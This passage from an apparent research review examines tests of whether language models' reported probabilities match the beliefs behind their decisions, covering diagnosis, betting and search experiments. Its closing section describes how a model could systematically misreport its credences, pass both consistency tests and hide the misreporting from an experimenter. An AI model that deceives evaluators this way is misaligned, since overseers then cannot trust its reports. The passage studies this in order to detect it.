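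To see why, suppose an agent chooses probabilities *q* at a credence of *p*, and *q*′ at a higher credence of *p*′. At *p*, she does at least as well with *q* as with *q*′, and at *p*′ she does at least as well with *q*′ as with *q*. If we write these facts as two inequalities and add them, the costs cancel, leaving

(*p*′ − *p*)(Σₐ *q*′ₐ*d*ₐ − Σₐ *q*ₐ*d*ₐ) ≥ 0.

Since *p*′ is above *p*, the second bracket can't be negative. If the cost is strictly convex, the bracket must be positive whenever the choice probabilities change.

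The experimenter doesn't know *d*ₐ, so she looks for any values that satisfy the condition. Sometimes there are none:

| Reported probability | Diagnoses | Rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 60% |

The shift towards diagnosing between 0.2 and 0.5 requires *d* to be larger for diagnosing than for ruling out, but the shift back between 0.5 and 0.8 requires it to be smaller. No utility function can meet both requirements, so these reports can't be the beliefs behind the decisions.

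If the share of diagnoses had instead fallen throughout as the reported probability of disease rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the model would have passed, because its decisions would fit an agent who prefers to diagnose healthy people. That preference would be bizarre, but the condition allows any preference about actions and outcomes.

When the model can also defer, the share of deferrals may rise and then fall as the reported probability increases. Deferring is an intermediate choice, so it makes sense for the model to defer most when it is unsure. Suppose that at a report of 0.1 the model diagnoses in 0% of cases, defers in 10% and rules out in 90%. At 0.5 the shares are 20%, 60% and 20%, and at 0.9 they are 80%, 15% and 5%. If *d* is 1 for diagnosing, 1/2 for deferring and 0 for ruling out, the average of *d* rises from 0.05 to 0.5 to 0.875.

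For questions with more than two possible outcomes, the condition becomes cyclic monotonicity. If we reassign the agent's choices among several credences in a cycle, so that each credence gets the choices made at another, her total expected utility must not rise.

### Why there is nothing else to test

Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are all an experimenter can test with the reports, decisions and outcomes from a single task. If both hold, there is a utility function and a cost under which an agent who really holds the reported beliefs would produce exactly the same data. When the choices are monotone, the proof uses a theorem from convex analysis to construct a cost that makes the observed choice probabilities optimal at every reported belief. When the reports are sufficient, drawing decisions from those probabilities also reproduces the observed relation between decisions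 and the disease. The constructed cost is convex but may not be strictly convex, so the proof allows slightly more agents than the original definition does.

The theorem applies even to some agents whose reports don't guide their decisions. For example, a program might report a random number for each patient and toss a coin to decide on the diagnosis. The decision adds no information to the report, and the choice probabilities never change, so they never move the wrong way. We can describe the program as an agent so averse to departing from a coin toss that she never does, however confident she is. Strict monotonicity, which requires the choice probabilities to change with the report, is therefore much better evidence that a reported belief guides decisions.

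### Results from four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and colic in crying infants. The heart disease and diabetes cases came from real patient records and survey data, and the fever and colic cases came from probability models built by an expert in paediatric medicine. For each task, they took 200 cases and repeated the questions five times. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The decision prompt asked whether the model could decide about the patient, and what it would decide if it had to. They counted a "no" to the first question as a deferral.

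All 16 combinations of task and model failed the sufficiency test. On a measure where zero means the decision adds no information, the estimates ranged from 0.02 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on the diabetes task to 0.42 for Llama on the crying infants task.

To see how much this mattered, the researchers trained one program to predict the disease from the report and another to predict it from both the report and the decision. They kept all five repetitions of each case together when splitting the data into training and test sets, so the programs couldn't succeed by recognising a patient.

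| Model | Average improvement from adding the decision | Tasks with strict monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

The improvement was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations. It averaged 16.3% for heart disease and 2.1% for fever. So the stronger models' reports left out some of what influenced their decisions, but usually not much.

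Nine of the 16 combinations showed strict monotonicity. Another six, including all four for diabetes, were compatible with weak monotonicity. A model that made the same decision for almost every patient would also be compatible with weak monotonicity, so these six are weak support for the reported beliefs. The remaining combination, Llama on fever, violated even weak monotonicity.

The researchers also tested a version of the ordinary probability question in which they told the model that they would score its answer by squared error. If this affected the model's reports, its answers to the two versions should differ by more than its repeated answers to the ordinary question differ from each other.

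| Model | Typical variation between repeated answers | Typical difference when the prompt announced the score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The announcement made little difference except to Llama. We would expect this if the other models were already giving their best estimates, but also if they didn't care about the score. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by announcing a penalty equal to the distance between the report and the outcome, as in the television station's original scheme. A model that wanted the best expected score should then move its reports to 0 or 1.

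Finally, they used the law of iterated expectation to test whether the reports were consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.3 chance of heart disease before it knows the patient's age. It also gives a 0.5 chance that the patient is under 50, and puts the chance of heart disease at 0.1 if the patient is under 50 and 0.4 otherwise. Its first answer should equal 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25, so it is off by 0.05. The models' errors were typically much larger than those of a simple prediction program trained on the true probabilities. No model was consistently the best, and doing well on the decision tests didn't guarantee doing well on this one.

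### One belief behind sixteen answers

When decisions are compared with a single report, any noise in that report looks like missing information. Smolin and Wilder instead treat the belief as a hidden number that each answer reflects imperfectly. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would have the higher average result.

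Each case came with 16 prompts in separate conversations. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". One asked for a decision without stating any payoffs. The other twelve asked for decisions at four levels of risk, each described in three ways. For kidney disease, one matched set looked like this:

| Framing | What the prompt describes | When to say yes |
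|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least 20% | above 0.2 |
| Error costs | Missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient | above 0.2 |
| Bet | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not | above 0.2 |

For each prompt, Smolin and Wilder fitted a curve on which the chance of a "yes" rises with the hidden belief *z*:

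ln(Pr(yes)/Pr(no)) = α + β ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)), with β above zero.

The model's threshold for that prompt is the belief at which it is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no". α and β are fitted to the model's answers, so the method doesn't assume that the model adopted the payoffs in the prompt. The numerical reports fix the scale of *z*.

They then inferred the belief in new cases from one kind of answer and used it to predict the other. For the most capable models, these predictions put two cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Allowing a second hidden number made no noticeable difference. For the best models, predictions from the numerical report alone achieved over 90% of the above-chance performance of predictions from all the other answers together.

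The most capable models also came close to meeting the sufficiency condition. Once Smolin and Wilder took the inferred belief into account, the decisions carried little further information about the outcome (less than 5% in relative terms). These models were newer than those that failed the earlier test, and a belief inferred from 16 answers contains less noise than a single report. However, the decision being tested was one of the 16 answers, which makes the condition easier to meet.

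Weaker models often had different thresholds for matched prompts. Many needed more confidence to accept a bet than to act on the equivalent threshold, which Smolin and Wilder note could be a form of risk aversion. They compared Google's Gemma 3 4B, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The gaps between framings largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three, and its thresholds were the closest to those in the prompts.

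A weaker model's answers can still reflect one belief. Suppose it says yes to the threshold prompt when a hidden number is above 0.2, but accepts the equivalent bet only when the same number is above 0.35. We can predict both answers from that number, but an experimenter who assumed that the model followed the stated payoffs would misread its response to the bet. An interpretationist could accept this as a belief, since it helps to predict what the model does.

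### How much of a belief comes from the reasoning

The hidden belief may change each time a model reasons about a case. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in each area, without asking for a number. They then copied each piece into five new conversations and asked for a probability in each one.

Shared reasoning explained about half of the variance in a model's reports on the same case. If the reports on one patient have a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.10), reports from conversations that continue from the same reasoning would have a variance of about 0.005 (a standard deviation of about 0.07).

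In a further experiment, they predicted a model's answers from other answers it gave after either the same reasoning or different reasoning about the same case. Answers that followed different reasoning were still useful predictors, which suggests that instances with the same weights often have similar beliefs. Answers that followed the same reasoning were generally better predictors. So when a report and a decision come from separate conversations, some of the mismatch may arise because the two instances reached different conclusions.

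### Bets against stated confidence

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found much larger gaps between models' reported beliefs and actions. They asked seven models about future events from the forecasting website Metaculus, and measured each model's confidence from its stated probability or from the token probabilities of a true-or-false answer. They then gave the model an imaginary $100 and a market price, told it whether to treat its utility as linear or logarithmic in money, and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs.

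Suppose a model has $100 and gives an event a probability of 0.6, while the market price implies 0.45. A bet on the event looks profitable to the model. With linear utility, it should bet all $100. With logarithmic utility, it should bet (0.6 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.45) of its money, or about $27. In both cases, it should bet that the event will happen.

No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its stated confidence favoured, and OpenAI's GPT-4o models bet against their stated confidence more often than not. Assuming logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet than betting nothing would have been. Difficulty with the task itself doesn't seem to be the reason, because when the bet was on a fair coin, every model except Google's Gemma 2 9B chose the right side at both prices tested.

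The side of a bet is better evidence of a model's beliefs than its size, because it depends less on the model's preferences. Someone who thinks the event has a 0.6 chance and cares only about the money might bet less than $27 if she dislikes risk, but she has no reason to bet against the event. She might bet against it if she valued money more when the event didn't happen, or had another stake in the outcome.

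The market price might also have changed the models' beliefs. A model that moved from 0.6 towards the market's 0.45 should still bet on the event unless it went below 0.45, so modest deference to the market can't explain a bet against the event. But a sample prompt told the model to form its own estimate before betting, so it may have reached a new figure, such as 0.4, and its bet would then match its belief at the time. Pal and colleagues found that models mostly bet on the same side under linear and logarithmic utility, so the bets weren't random. They seem to depend on something stable that the earlier confidence measure didn't capture.

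Two further experiments avoid assuming a particular utility function. In one, a model could answer a trivia question directly or use a search tool described to it as reliable. A model might reasonably set its threshold for searching at 50% confidence or at 90%, so Pal and colleagues only checked whether it searched less as its confidence rose. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that searches always fell as confidence rose, most scores were positive but well below 1. Scores were about 0 for Mistral's model when using its stated confidence and for Llama 3.1 8B when using token probabilities. In the other experiment, a user challenged the model's answer. Models generally defended their answers more often when they were more confident, but the tendency was only moderate.

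Across the experiments, the average correlation between calibration and consistency was only 0.17, compared with 0.51 between task accuracy and consistency. Both figures are rough because they are based on only seven models. All seven are older than GPT-5.6 Terra, so the results may not contradict Smolin and Wilder's finding that the strongest models act in line with their beliefs.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models often state their uncertainty accurately but act as if mistakes barely matter, even when the penalties are severe. This needn't count against the reported beliefs, though it is a serious fault in a model that is supposed to follow the user's payoffs. A model that answered every question above 20% confidence, whatever the penalty, could satisfy both of the conditions in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, because those conditions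 don't require the model to weigh errors according to the stated penalties.

### What the tests still assume

Even if we don't assume that we know a model's payoffs, we still have to assume that its utility function doesn't depend on details of the case. Suppose a model reports a 0.3 probability of disease for each of 100 children and 100 adults, and sincerely believes it. In fact, 20% of the children and 40% of the adults have the disease. The model diagnoses every child and no adults because it thinks that missing the disease in a child is worse. Its decisions therefore help to predict who is ill, so its reports fail the sufficiency test even though they are honest. The model isn't using hidden knowledge of who is ill, since it diagnoses the group with fewer cases.

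The tests also assume that the report and the decision come from one agent with one belief. This is more plausible if the model first reasons about the case and the experimenter then asks for the report and the decision in separate copies of that conversation, as Smolin and Wilder did. If each instance is a separate mind, the two answers still come from different minds, but those minds share the earlier reasoning.

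Even if a model meets these assumptions, it can pass both tests while misreporting its credences in a consistent way. For example, a model might diagnose a disease whenever its credence is above 0.4, but always report half its credence. It has the same credence for all patients with the same report, so its decision adds no information beyond the report. It also diagnoses more often as its reports rise, switching at a report of 0.2.

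For yes-or-no events, any relabelling of honest reports that preserves their order will also pass. Passing the two conditions can therefore be evidence for the order of a model's reports but not for their values. Comparing the halved reports with outcomes would show that they are too low, but a model that sincerely underestimated the risk would produce the same record. Yamin and colleagues accept that a sophisticated agent could deceive the experimenter and still pass.

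State-dependent utility creates the same difficulty without dishonesty in the ordinary sense. The forecaster who values a prize more when it rains exaggerates the chance of rain, but her higher credences still lead to higher reports, so she passes the tests. The tests can't rule out such exaggeration because they allow an action's utility to depend on the state in any way.

To recover the values as well as the order, an experimenter has to assume something about payoffs again. Smolin and Wilder's threshold prompts show how this could work. If the model that halves its reports were told to diagnose when the probability is above 0.2, and applied that rule to its true credence, it would switch at a report of 0.1, and the mismatch would expose the misreporting. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to the instructed ones, which is some evidence that its reports and decisions use the same scale.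 But this inference assumes that the model applies the instructed threshold to its real belief. A model could hide its misreporting by applying the threshold to the false number, and would then switch at a report of exactly 0.2.
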